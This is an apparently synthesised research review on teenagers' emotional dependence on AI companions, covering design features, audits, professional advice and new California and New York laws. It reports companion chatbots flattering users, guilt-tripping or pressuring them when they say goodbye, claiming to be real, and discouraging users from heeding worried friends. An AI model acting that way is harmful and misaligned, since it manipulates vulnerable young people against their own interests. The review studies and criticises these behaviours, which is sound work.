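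In the next round Leo begins the same way, but the character sounds hurt and says that Leo calls him names too. The change stops Leo from memorising a script. It also reminds him that he does call Adam a name, and he decides to offer to stop.

The app ends practice on this conversation after two rounds, or sooner if Leo can say his opening line and answer one objection without looking at the screen. It doesn't reopen practice until he has talked to Adam. If Thursday passes and he hasn't, the app suggests a smaller step rather than a third round. He could text Adam to say there's something he wants to talk about on the way home, or tell someone he trusts. The limit of two is a judgement, since none of these trials compared stopping rules, but Kumar and colleagues found gains after only one or two rounds of feedback.

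On Thursday Adam says "OK" and starts talking about football, without arguing or looking hurt. Leo hasn't practised for that, and he spends the rest of the walk wondering whether it worked. At lunch on Friday, Adam calls him Leo. Another boy still calls him Squeak, and Leo has to decide, without rehearsing, whether to say something to him too.

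## Which other product features encourage or limit dependence?

The app in Leo's example ended the exercise after two rounds and left him to talk to Adam. A companion app has no such stopping point. Its designers also decide how readily the chatbot agrees, what it remembers, how it replies when the user leaves, and whether it points the user towards other people. Any of these choices could make the product harder to stop using.

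### Habitual agreement

Companies train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer, and people often prefer replies that take their side. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes the result, sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters users or mirrors their beliefs.

The synthesis *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, March 2026) explains why this might matter more in adolescence. Neugnot-Cerioli took questions from AI companies to specialists in child development, mental health and online safety, and then to a two-day workshop. She argues that teenagers learn from being wrong about people. If a boy jokes about a classmate and nobody laughs, he has a reason to rethink the joke, but less of one if a chatbot tells him the others were too sensitive.

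Consultation can't establish how much an agreeable chatbot contributes to dependence. Thao Ha contributed to the synthesis, so it isn't independent support for her account of lost practice.

Making a chatbot disagree more to limit dependence could instead deepen attachment. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research in which apparent disagreement made a chatbot seem more like someone with a personality. The effect probably depends on whom the disagreement is about. "He may have been embarrassed" turns a boy's attention to his classmate, whereas "I'm disappointed in you" prompts him to repair his relationship with the chatbot.

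### Remembered details

Memory gives a companion much of its appeal. In *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026), one user said that when a character remembered something unprompted, "It feels like he is a real person."

The October 2026 paper draws on interviews with 14 users of companions and virtual characters. Eight of them talked in detail about memory, and several complained about accurate memories that came up at the wrong moment. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days earlier. Another wanted an iced drink and got a reminder not to have anything cold.

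Guo and colleagues turned these complaints into Reconsider, a set of instructions for the model. Before using a remembered detail, the model checks whether it is still true, whether the user would permit its use, whether it adds anything, whether there is a reason to use it now, and how much of it the reply needs. The model then ignores the detail, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first.

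Suppose a girl tells her companion in October that her friend Maya ignored her at a party. The girls make up, and in November she asks for ideas for Maya's birthday present. If the companion mentions the party, it could revive the quarrel. Under Reconsider, the memory of the quarrel fails the first check, but the companion can still use the fact that Maya likes drawing.

The researchers compared replies with and without Reconsider in 80 scenarios, using five models. Two AI judges, which weren't told which replies used Reconsider, preferred those replies by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. For the GPT and Claude models, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The judges' scores also varied with the family of model that wrote the replies, and no users of AI companions rated the replies.

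Even if users agreed with the judges, that wouldn't show that Reconsider reduces dependence. Users may grow more attached to a companion that remembers tactfully, because it is a better companion. Tactful memory could still spare a teenager other harms, such as constant reminders of a friend's old mistakes.

Namvarpour and colleagues propose letting users inspect, correct, delete and transfer what a companion remembers, and barring companies from using memory to make the companion seem irreplaceable. They acknowledge that this control could backfire, because a user who owns the shared history may feel more attached to it.

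### Goodbyes and claims of need

People often say goodbye to chatbots, although they could just close the app. De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the longest conversations. A message shown when users say goodbye therefore reaches the most engaged users most often.

The researchers audited six popular companion apps to see how they respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o simulated the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times per app and classified the replies. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being,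 produced no manipulative replies. Including it would lower the average to 31%.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, pressed the user for an answer, hinted at something worth staying for, described physically holding the user back, or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. These replies came after only four exchanges on new accounts or in fresh chats, so they didn't depend on a long relationship. The audit can't establish that the companies intended them. Character.AI, for example, hosts millions of characters that users created, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may plead with the user to stay without any instruction from the company.

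The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 US adults. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye when told to, and randomly received one of six replies, five using the tactics and one neutral. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange ending in one of these replies (the neutral one was slightly different) and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

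| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

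Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell did. Curiosity and anger helped explain why they stayed, but enjoyment didn't. In a sample of those who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite. One answered the chatbot's pleas with the reassurance, "You have been more than enough."

The paper's figure of an increase in engagement of up to 14 times looks large mainly because people who got a neutral farewell wrote almost nothing. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 extra seconds, which is good evidence that wording can delay someone who wants to leave, but a delay that short isn't dependence. If a teenager got such a reply every night, she might lose sleep, or she might learn to ignore it.

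Of the five tactics, claiming to need the user kept people in the chat for the shortest time, but this is probably weak evidence about teenagers who are attached to a companion. Participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and guilt didn't explain why anyone stayed. The researchers had doubted that people would feel much guilt after such a short chat. The teenagers in the Drexel posts who felt guilty were writing about companions they cared about. The hint doesn't need such a bond. In another experiment, it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

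Pressure can also come earlier in a conversation. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with a companion that had hidden goals, and some felt pushed when it kept asking about their feelings. Learning about the goals afterwards made some participants feel more in control and left others disenchanted.

### The Drexel team's priorities

Namvarpour and colleagues organise their recommendations under four principles. A companion should serve different users' needs, avoid exploiting attachment, combine warmth with honesty about what it is, and be easy to leave. They want conversations to reach natural stopping points. When a user leaves, the companion shouldn't show jealousy, neediness or distress, or suggest that it has been abandoned.

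Leaving the companion for good should be easy too. Users should be able to pause it without losing their data, reset part of its memory, or take their history elsewhere. The team suggests enforcing all this with software outside the language model that would check each reply before the user sees it. If the model wrote "I'll be so lonely without you," the software could replace it with "Bye, have a good evening."

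The researchers haven't tested these proposals, but the case for a plain goodbye is still strong because it takes away nothing the user asked for. Role-play needs an exception, since a teenager writing a tragedy may want a character to beg someone not to leave. The software would have to distinguish between a character leaving the scene and the teenager leaving the app.

### OpenAI's rules and how ChatGPT followed them

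OpenAI has adopted some similar rules. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17 that December, in the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for that age group the following August. Under the updated rules, ChatGPT shouldn't use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

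For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. These included 168 prompts on development and relationships, run on accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. ChatGPT consistently refused romantic and sexual role-play. Most of its other replies to these prompts were much the same as before the launch. It gave its favourite colour as "Probably deep blue" and told one tester, "I'm glad our chats are something you enjoy." When a tester confessed to a crush, it said it couldn't return the feelings, then offered to keep chatting "in a friendly way."

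*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the group gave the product its worst rating in October. That rating also reflects failures unrelated to dependence, including weak responses to mental health crises. The group judged friend-like talk strictly, objecting even to "I understand." If ChatGPT claims to have a favourite colour, it may break OpenAI's rule without making anyone dependent. The testers were posing as teenagers, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing.

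Torney and Radesky (2026), in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, identify a tension in the design. Teenagers can set ChatGPT's style to "friendly" and turn up its warmth and enthusiasm, and a warm voice may affect them even if ChatGPT follows the rules about what it can't claim.

The published ratings of other companies' chatbots are less specific. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which is partly funded by industry, rates Google's Gemini with teen protections as high risk and Meta AI as unacceptable. Common Sense Media rates Anthropic's Claude as moderate risk. These are overall ratings, so a better one doesn't show that a chatbot handles emotional reliance well. Character.AI went further and closed open-ended chat to minors.

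### Sessions without an end

Unlike a human friend, an AI companion is available all night. *Top 4 Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Davidson, 2026) summarises the work of researchers who are concerned about a longer-term version of this problem, that the relationship itself has no natural end. One of their proposals is to write an ending into the companion's story, in which the character matures and leaves. That might prevent an indefinite attachment, but a scheduled loss could also hurt users, as Replika users grieved when the company changed their companions. A milder step is to end a late-night session without ending the relationship.

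OpenAI offers break reminders and Quiet Hours, a period when a teenager can't use the app. Common Sense Media's testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. Both appeared in single chats of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half. Testers who sent close to 400 prompts across several chats over three hours saw none. A teenager who opens a new chat for each subject could therefore use the app for hours without seeing a reminder.

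Quiet Hours worked better, although changing the device's time zone bypassed them. Parents can set them only if the teenager links the two accounts, which the teenager can unlink at any time.

These checks show whether the features work as advertised, but not whether a teenager who gets a reminder goes to bed, messages a friend or opens another app. Abrupt limits could also cause the most distress to the users who most need them, so it seems better to warn users before access ends. One writer in the Drexel posts woke to find the site unavailable and had a panic attack, and another built a replacement because waiting for the site to return was unbearable.

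A time limit also applies equally to an hour spent writing a pirate story and an hour spent confiding in the companion. The experts Neugnot-Cerioli consulted had more confidence in systems with a clear purpose. A session with a purpose can end without a timer once that purpose is met, as Leo's practice did.

### Referral to real people

When Common Sense Media's testers described trouble with another person, such as an aggressive brother, ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult. It rarely did so when the possible problem was the teenager's relationship with ChatGPT. When one tester wrote that friends thought the tester talked to it too much, ChatGPT acknowledged their concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The friends were already involved, which is what a referral is meant to achieve. A better reply might have been "They may miss you. Could you see one of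 them this week?"

ChatGPT did better at involving adults in serious situations. Psychiatrists had picked out 201 mental health prompts that called for a crisis resource. Among replies to these, the share encouraging the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% before the launch to 94% after it, while the share naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. But ChatGPT also gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that didn't call for any, and a teenager who sees such advice constantly may stop reading it.

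Referring teenagers to human help can also conflict with letting them control what a chatbot remembers. A tester told ChatGPT about going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking and asked it to forget the exchange. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the details from memory, but also recommended talking to an adult. The Drexel priorities favour a user's right to delete, while Common Sense Media considered the response a breach of OpenAI's rule against helping minors hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver. A reasonable compromise would be to let teenagers delete ordinary confidences, but have the chatbot keep urging them to get help in any conversation that has revealed a possible emergency.

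OpenAI can also alert a parent directly in some high-risk situations. Testers described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, but no alert arrived. OpenAI said alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer.

All these figures are based on what ChatGPT wrote. A referral reduces dependence only if the teenager then talks to someone, and the tests couldn't measure whether that happened.

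### Which changes have been tried on minors

None of the research described here changed one of the six features for teenagers and then measured their dependence. The closest experiment with minors, by Kim and colleagues, compared a warm chatbot with a more informational one, but the children only read transcripts.

| Feature | Recommended alternative | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual agreement | Replies that consider the other person's side | None; the case rests on expert judgement |
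| Memory of personal details | User control, and checks before raising a detail | AI judges compared sample replies |
| Claims to miss or need the user | No jealousy, neediness or distress | Experiments with adults |
| Messages that discourage leaving | A plain goodbye | Experiments with adults |
| Unlimited sessions | Break reminders and Quiet Hours | Testers posing as teenagers checked whether they worked |
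| Little referral to people | Encouragement to contact a friend or adult | Testers posing as teenagers checked the wording |

### What companies stand to lose

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so they gain when people stay longer. Attachment can keep users paying. One writer in the Drexel posts kept renewing a paid plan because "losing access felt unbearable." A company that makes its companion easier to leave may lose customers to a competitor whose companion is harder to leave.

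Companies do have a commercial reason to avoid the crudest tactics. Adults who read about a companion grabbing the user's arm or begging them to stay were much more inclined to quit the app. But the hint about "one more thing" kept people longest and made them no more inclined to quit than a neutral farewell did, so competition might eliminate the begging but not the hint. Flourish, the app with no manipulative goodbyes, is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time of the audit. That fits the commercial explanation for such goodbyes, but a single app can't establish it.

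General chatbots face a similar conflict. As one tester described escalating sleeplessness and hearing voices, ChatGPT showed two replies and asked which the tester preferred. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked for a rating on the App Store. Choosing between replies records only what a user likes at that moment, so a company that judges replies this way may end up favouring those that comfort a teenager over those that encourage her to talk to a parent.

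Companies could use the same kind of comparison to find out what reduces dependence. With the consent of teenagers and their parents, they could randomly vary the goodbye message or the memory settings, then ask the teenagers a month later how hard they find it to stop and how often they see their friends. The companies would also learn how much each change reduces use, and outsiders could judge the trade-off if both results were published.

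## What do professional and children's organisations advise?

Parents, doctors and teachers can't wait for companies to run long trials, so professional bodies and children's organisations have been giving advice based on the available evidence. They agree that a chatbot should make clear that it is a chatbot and shouldn't be designed to make children depend on it, but they disagree about whether teenagers should have AI companions at all. Some also give advice on supervision that is hard to reconcile with what they say about privacy.

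### Whether under-18s should use companions

The strictest advice came early, from Common Sense Media. It concluded that nobody under 18 should use apps made for companionship, as Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* reported on 30 April 2025. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* explains the "unacceptable" rating. In tests, companions often claimed to be real and to eat or sleep. When testers said their friends were worried about how much they used the app, companions discouraged them from listening to those friends. Companions also readily supported plans to drop out of school or move out.

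The tests are good evidence about the products, but not about how many teenagers get such replies or how the replies affect them. Common Sense Media now also cites its own survey of teenagers, which was still running in May 2025, after it issued the advice. Most users in that survey still spent more time with friends than with AI companions, so the organisation accepts that most teenagers seem to keep these relationships in perspective.

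The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (AACAP), which represents over 11,000 psychiatrists, is nearly as strict. Its July fact sheet, *AI Chatbots* (2026), tells parents that companions aren't safe for children and advises parents to strongly consider restricting or removing access. But it also suggests discouraging teenagers from using companions "until they are mature enough", which implies that some will be ready before others and leaves parents to judge when.

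Paediatricians are less strict about chatbots in general. In the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Counseling Patients and Families on Using AI Chatbots* (June 2026), a clinician asks whether to tell families to avoid them altogether, especially for under-15s. The academy replies that this is probably neither realistic nor helpful, because search engines, social media and games now include chatbots. It thinks AI tools may give young adolescents a place to practise for relationships and share feelings without being judged. It is warier of companion apps and passes on Common Sense Media's advice against them. The two academies therefore disagree less than it first appears, though neither position clearly covers a teenager who uses ChatGPT as a friend.

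Gill, writing for the American Institute for Boys and Men in December 2025, opposes a blanket ban. He argues that some teenagers would lose the only listener they regularly turn to, and that companies would have less reason to build tools that coach teenagers and then send them back to people. He also considers age a crude measure of risk, because vulnerability rises again when young adults leave home and many under-18s have good support offline.

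Gill's strongest point is about age. In testimony to the US Senate, Prinstein (2025), the chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association (APA), listed the erosion of social skills among the risks to adolescents, but he put adolescence at roughly 10 to 25. If the concern is a developing brain, there is no particular reason to draw the line at 18. Gill's point about lonely teenagers is harder to weigh. He thinks that both the benefits and the risks are greatest among isolated and distressed boys, so a ban would protect them from the risks but also deprive them of the benefits.

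The American Psychological Association (APA) hasn't taken either side. UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails* (2025) reports that the APA's first advisory on AI and adolescents, released on 3 June 2025, found the effects "nuanced and complex". The advisory called on developers to protect young people from manipulation and from the erosion of real-world relationships. In November, the APA released a second, *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), which is mainly about mental health support but also covers chatbots that people use as friends. It calls for age-appropriate design and testing but not for a minimum age for companions.

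### What a chatbot should admit and what it shouldn't fake

The APA wants developers to disclose "clearly and persistently" that the user is talking to an AI. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, takes a similar view. *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025) lists recommendations for UNICEF's updated guidance, including that chatbots should state explicitly that they aren't human and should not be intentionally designed to create emotional dependency.

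The principle here is honesty, which requires more than a label. The APA also asks developers to explain what a product is for, what it isn't for, and what they do with users' data. Its call for persistent reminders doesn't address Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument that reminders could hurt lonely users, because they made that argument three months later.

The easiest chatbot simulations to rule out are those that deceive users. The APA wants laws against chatbots posing as psychologists or doctors, and limits on those that misrepresent their capacity for emotion. Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker go further in *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a May 2026 viewpoint in *JAMA Pediatrics*. They want no sexual content in products that minors use, and they object even to a chatbot saying "I understand you", because it plays on a teenager's need to belong. They would allow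 rapport that serves a specific goal, such as tutoring or therapy, but never rapport meant only to build attachment.

Designers can use that as a test by asking what a product's warmth is for. In the app that helped Leo prepare to talk to Adam, a kind word could help him try again. A product that offers only company would fail the test, however gently it spoke. The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), which ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, issued in November with UNICEF and others, is looser. It requires safeguards against "unhealthy emotional attachment" but doesn't define where healthy attachment ends, and a company that sells companions has an interest in a lenient definition.

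Memory is a harder case, because protecting a teenager from dependence can conflict with protecting her privacy. The APA recommends limiting a chatbot's memory to avoid creating the illusion of a continuous relationship. Gill would keep memory off unless the user turns it on, but he also thinks companions could use what they remember to spot signs of dependence or withdrawal. A companion can only detect that a girl has stopped mentioning her friends, for example, if it keeps a record of her social life.

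### What parents and schools can do

The American Academy of Pediatrics suggests that parents start with questions that don't sound accusing, such as "Can you show me how it works?", or by asking how the teenager's friends use it. Families can agree on rules in a media plan and choose the most protective privacy settings. Parents can also remind teenagers that they don't have to tell a chatbot the truth. Both the Academy and the APA advise watching for changes in sleep, withdrawal from other people, and mentions of an AI friend.

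AACAP recommends that parents use AI tools with their children and set clear limits. If parents can't control a child's use of companions, or notice related changes in mood or behaviour, it advises them to see the child's doctor, who can refer the child to a specialist. Radesky and colleagues suggest parental controls that prevent downloads. They also want clinicians to address why a teenager seeks out AI companionship, for example by helping her find offline activities that match her interests. This makes sense if the compensation hypothesis is right, because removing the app wouldn't address a teenager's lack of friends.

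The APA tells clinicians to encourage patients to use AI for practice and not as a replacement for people. A patient with social anxiety might use a chatbot to rehearse introducing herself, as long as she then introduces herself to a person.

The APA recommends that schools teach AI literacy in the core curriculum with hands-on activities, and that pupils learn that these systems predict text and don't understand the user. ITU and its co-signatories want such lessons for every child, and training for teachers. Lessons may well make pupils better at judging a chatbot's advice, but they are less certain to stop pupils becoming attached to it.

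Much of this advice assumes that a capable adult has time to help. Gill notes that US schools averaged 376 students per counsellor in 2023–24, compared with a recommended 250. According to EPIC's *In New Policy Statement, American Academy of Pediatrics Sounds Alarm* (2026), the paediatricians' January policy statement on children's digital lives goes beyond advice to families and makes regulating platform design a central recommendation.

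### When monitoring removes the privacy

AACAP lists private conversations first among the reasons companions appeal to young people. It also advises parents to monitor their child's online activity, and to supervise more closely if the child is depressed. If monitoring means reading the chats, it could remove the privacy that made a teenager willing to talk, especially for depressed teenagers, who may have the most to say.

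The APA recognises that for some young people a chatbot may be the "only private or psychologically safe outlet", particularly if their home is unsafe. Suppose a 15-year-old whose father has said he would throw out a gay son asks a chatbot whether he might be gay. If his father reads the chat, the boy could become homeless. But if the boy also writes in that chat that he has a plan to kill himself, an adult who reads it could save his life. Parents could therefore fail him either by always reading his chats or by never reading them.

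The usual warning signs are also ambiguous for this boy. The APA tells users that hiding their chatbot use can be a sign of over-reliance, but he has a good reason to hide it.

Asking a teenager to show how he uses a chatbot, as the paediatricians suggest, leaves him some control over what his parents see, but it also lets him hide the worst of it. Parents who read everything can miss things too, since those Yu and colleagues interviewed tended to react to single alarming messages. AACAP's advice to supervise depressed teenagers more closely is easier to defend than routine reading of every teenager's chats, because the danger is more specific. None of the research described so far tested whether monitoring makes teenagers safer or just sends them to an app their parents haven't heard of.

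Companies can collect data from chats that parents can't see. Firmino, who researched more than 100 companions for a thesis and analysed 11 in depth, found that many promoted "100 per cent private, anonymous chats" while collecting sensitive data. Some companies admitted using the data for training or to improve their advertising. The American Academy of Pediatrics cites a survey in which 76% of teenagers were somewhat or very concerned that AI was collecting their personal information without their knowledge.

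ITU and its co-signatories want companies to get parents' informed consent before processing a child's data. This protects children from companies, but it also means that a child needs a parent's permission to ask an AI companion a private question. In the same statement, they recognise children's "evolving capacities", the principle that children gradually become able to exercise their rights without adults. On that principle, a 17-year-old has a stronger claim to a private conversation than an 11-year-old, but a single consent rule for all under-18s applies equally to both.

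The statement also says that children have a right to be heard, and calls for a diverse group of them to take part at every stage of AI policy and design. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, updated in 2025, drew on a study of children and caregivers in twelve countries. Regulators can listen to children without letting them make the final decision. Most of the adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment preferred the chatbot that promised always to be there, which a regulator could treat as a reason to allow such promises or to worry about them. Either way, the regulator would need to ask teenagers to know what they would lose if such promises were restricted.

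### Who should have to show that a product is safe

Companies now release AI companions, and researchers, journalists and bereaved families then find out what goes wrong. Gill calls this "ship and see" and wants to replace it with "prove and then scale". A company would first have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, showing that its product does no net harm to young people's emotional and social development, with particular attention to vulnerable boys.

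The APA likewise wants governments to require that any AI system open to minors be tested independently before release for harm to their psychological and social development. ITU and its co-signatories ask companies to do their own assessments of the effects on children's rights. That is a weaker check, but Firmino found no disclosed assessment of this kind for any of the apps reviewed.

A "no net harm" standard could also allow a product that hurts some children. If a companion made 90 teenagers slightly happier but led ten others to lose their closest friends, the average might look fine. The extra attention to vulnerable boys would help, provided the testers measured friendships as well as mood.

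Gill's rule also poses a practical difficulty, because nobody can show that years of use are safe until some minors have used the product for years. A strict version would therefore keep companions from most teenagers for some time, much as the ban he opposes would. Unlike the ban, it would let a company gain access to teenagers by showing that its product is safe, starting with a small group.

### Evidence and precaution

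| Advice | Main principle | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| No companion apps before 18 | Protection from harm | Tests of the products, plus precaution about long-term effects |
| Say that the chatbot is an AI | Honesty | Experiments on how children see machines, but none on dependence |
| Don't design for attachment | Protection and honesty | Experiments with adults and teenagers' own accounts |
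| Practise with AI, then talk to people | Developing autonomy | Small trials, few of them with adolescents |
| Ask teenagers open questions about their use | Privacy and autonomy | Clinical judgement |
| Monitor teenagers' online activity | Protection from harm | Clinical judgement |
| Test products before release | Protection from harm | Precaution |
| Involve children in policy and design | The right to be heard | Children's rights, whatever the effect on loneliness |

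Some of the evidence comes from adolescents. Common Sense Media reports that 13- and 14-year-olds are significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a companion's advice, which supports extra protection for the youngest teenagers. Radesky and colleagues cite a study in which 65% of 6- to 10-year-olds believed an AI assistant could be a friend and 41% would trust it with a secret, but that study looked at younger children and voice assistants.

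Gill acknowledges that the evidence is weak but argues for precaution because the risks are high. UNICEF (2026) notes that even basic data are missing, such as how many children use AI in each country and what they use it for. How much precaution is justified depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A ban needs more evidence than a rule that stops AI companions from begging users to stay, because an unnecessary ban would deprive some teenagers of a source of comfort or practice, while an unnecessary rule against begging would do them almost no harm.

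The organisations' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely on each other. The APA recommends Common Sense Media's materials to parents, the paediatricians cite both organisations, and Radesky has received research grants from Common Sense Media. Errors can spread this way. The APA states that 33% of teenagers would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person. The figure appears to come from Common Sense Media's survey, in which 33% of teenagers *who used companions* had chosen to discuss something serious with one instead of a person. That is about 24% of all the teenagers surveyed, and some of them may have done it only once.

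## Should the law keep minors away from AI companions?

Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025, after families sued the company, alleging that its chatbots contributed to teenagers' deaths. Laws in California and New York let minors use companions but restrict how the companions behave. A bill before the US Congress would bar minors from using them.

### What Character.AI took away

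The company cut minors' chat time in stages and then offered them Stories, a format in which a teenager picks characters and a genre, writes a premise or has the software suggest one, and chooses what happens next. She keeps the characters but can't tell them about her day. Stories may be a fair substitute for someone like the 14-year-old who invented a troupe of travelling actors, but it is a poor one for a teenager who went to the app for comfort.

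Teenagers' reactions online ranged from grief and anger to relief at losing a habit they had struggled to break. There seems to be no good published evidence of where they went next, which matters because some of the alternatives are worse. When De Freitas and colleagues audited how companion apps respond to users saying goodbye, PolyBuzz and Talkie responded manipulatively about twice as often as Character.AI.

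The closure was also a chance to study what happens to teenagers who lose a companion. Users just under 18 lost open-ended chat while users just over 18 kept it, and the two groups are otherwise much alike. Comparing their loneliness and friendships a few weeks later would have come close to a randomised trial, at least for older teenagers. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### California's reminders for known minors

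California's first law on AI companions, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition doesn't depend on how a chatbot is marketed, Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect California's newer law, which uses the same definition, to cover some general-purpose chatbots too.

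An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI and take reasonable measures against sexual images and suggestions. At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, it must also remind the user that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break. Even if these reminders work, a girl who chats for an hour every night would never see one. A 14-year-old who gave a false birth year wouldn't see one either, because the operator wouldn't know his age.

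Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, saying it would effectively ban minors from using the technology. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he argued that the state couldn't prepare young people for a world full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether". He promised to work on another bill the following year.

### Adam's Law

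On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that chooses the second option can loosen the default limits only for people it actually knows are adults. So an adult who wants a longer chat would still have to establish their age.

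Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. Eichen and Leong explain that California will rely mainly on phones and computers to provide this information. Whoever sets up an account enters the user's age, and the operating system sends apps a signal showing one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The app doesn't need to check a passport or scan a face. But if a boy enters a false age when he sets up his phone, every app may receive the same false signal.

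A chatbot opened in a web browser may receive no age signal. In that case, the operator has to meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Under the attorney general's proposed regulations for that law, operators couldn't rely on a user's own word but could use facial age estimation, government identification, or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else.

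Companies that admit children must by default turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations, end a continuous session after one hour, and limit chatting to two hours a day across all of the company's companions. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can return to stored conversations and can have fuller memory if the company has effective safeguards.

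The law also requires reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour by companions, including claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in a child, discouraging breaks, encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support, and flattering a child out of proportion to the context. Companions must also give periodic notices that they are AI. These rules cover nearly all the features that may encourage dependence, though no study has yet shown that changing those features makes teenagers less dependent.

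In a suicide emergency, the operator can notify a linked parent, if this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. That choice could protect a boy whose father has threatened to throw out a gay son, but it also means the operator won't tell some parents about the emergency.

Before releasing a new companion, a company must assess its risks to children and take steps to reduce them. Independent audits must begin by 2029, but companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Most dedicated companion apps probably earn less than that, so the products built most deliberately for attachment may go unaudited the longest. But the exemption addresses a startup group's objection that the costs would be disproportionate, which is recorded in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023*, an analysis of a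 companion bill. A children's advocacy institute thought the same bill didn't go far enough.

SB 1119 repeals the older law's rules for known minors when it takes effect, which Eichen and Leong say is 1 January 2027, but its new protections don't start until 1 July. On a plain reading, California will not require companions to remind minors to take breaks during those six months. Operators will still need a suicide protocol, and a notice if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human.

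### New York's 12 unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That includes ChatGPT as well as Replika. The law bars operators from providing 12 features to minors, and several of these bans would rule out familiar chatbot lines.

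| Barred feature | A reply it seems to rule out |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is a human or living character, or has human emotions | "I hate that happened to you." |
| Implying a personal relationship with the user | "I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." |
| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals | "Probably deep blue," when asked for its favourite colour |
| Raising the user's emotions without being asked | "Are you okay?" in the middle of karaoke |
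| Using personal details from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | A question on Thursday about the chemistry test that a girl mentioned on Monday |

The other seven cover flattery, deceiving minors about the system being a machine, encouraging self-harm or drug use, urging secrecy or isolation, putting engagement ahead of safety, sexual content, and any other feature that the attorney general identifies as simulating companionship or deceiving minors. Much of the list addresses ways a companion could create emotional dependence, though it doesn't name dependence itself.

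New York lets minors use chatbots but comes close to banning them from using chatbots as companions. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes Governor Hochul as saying that minors will no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends".

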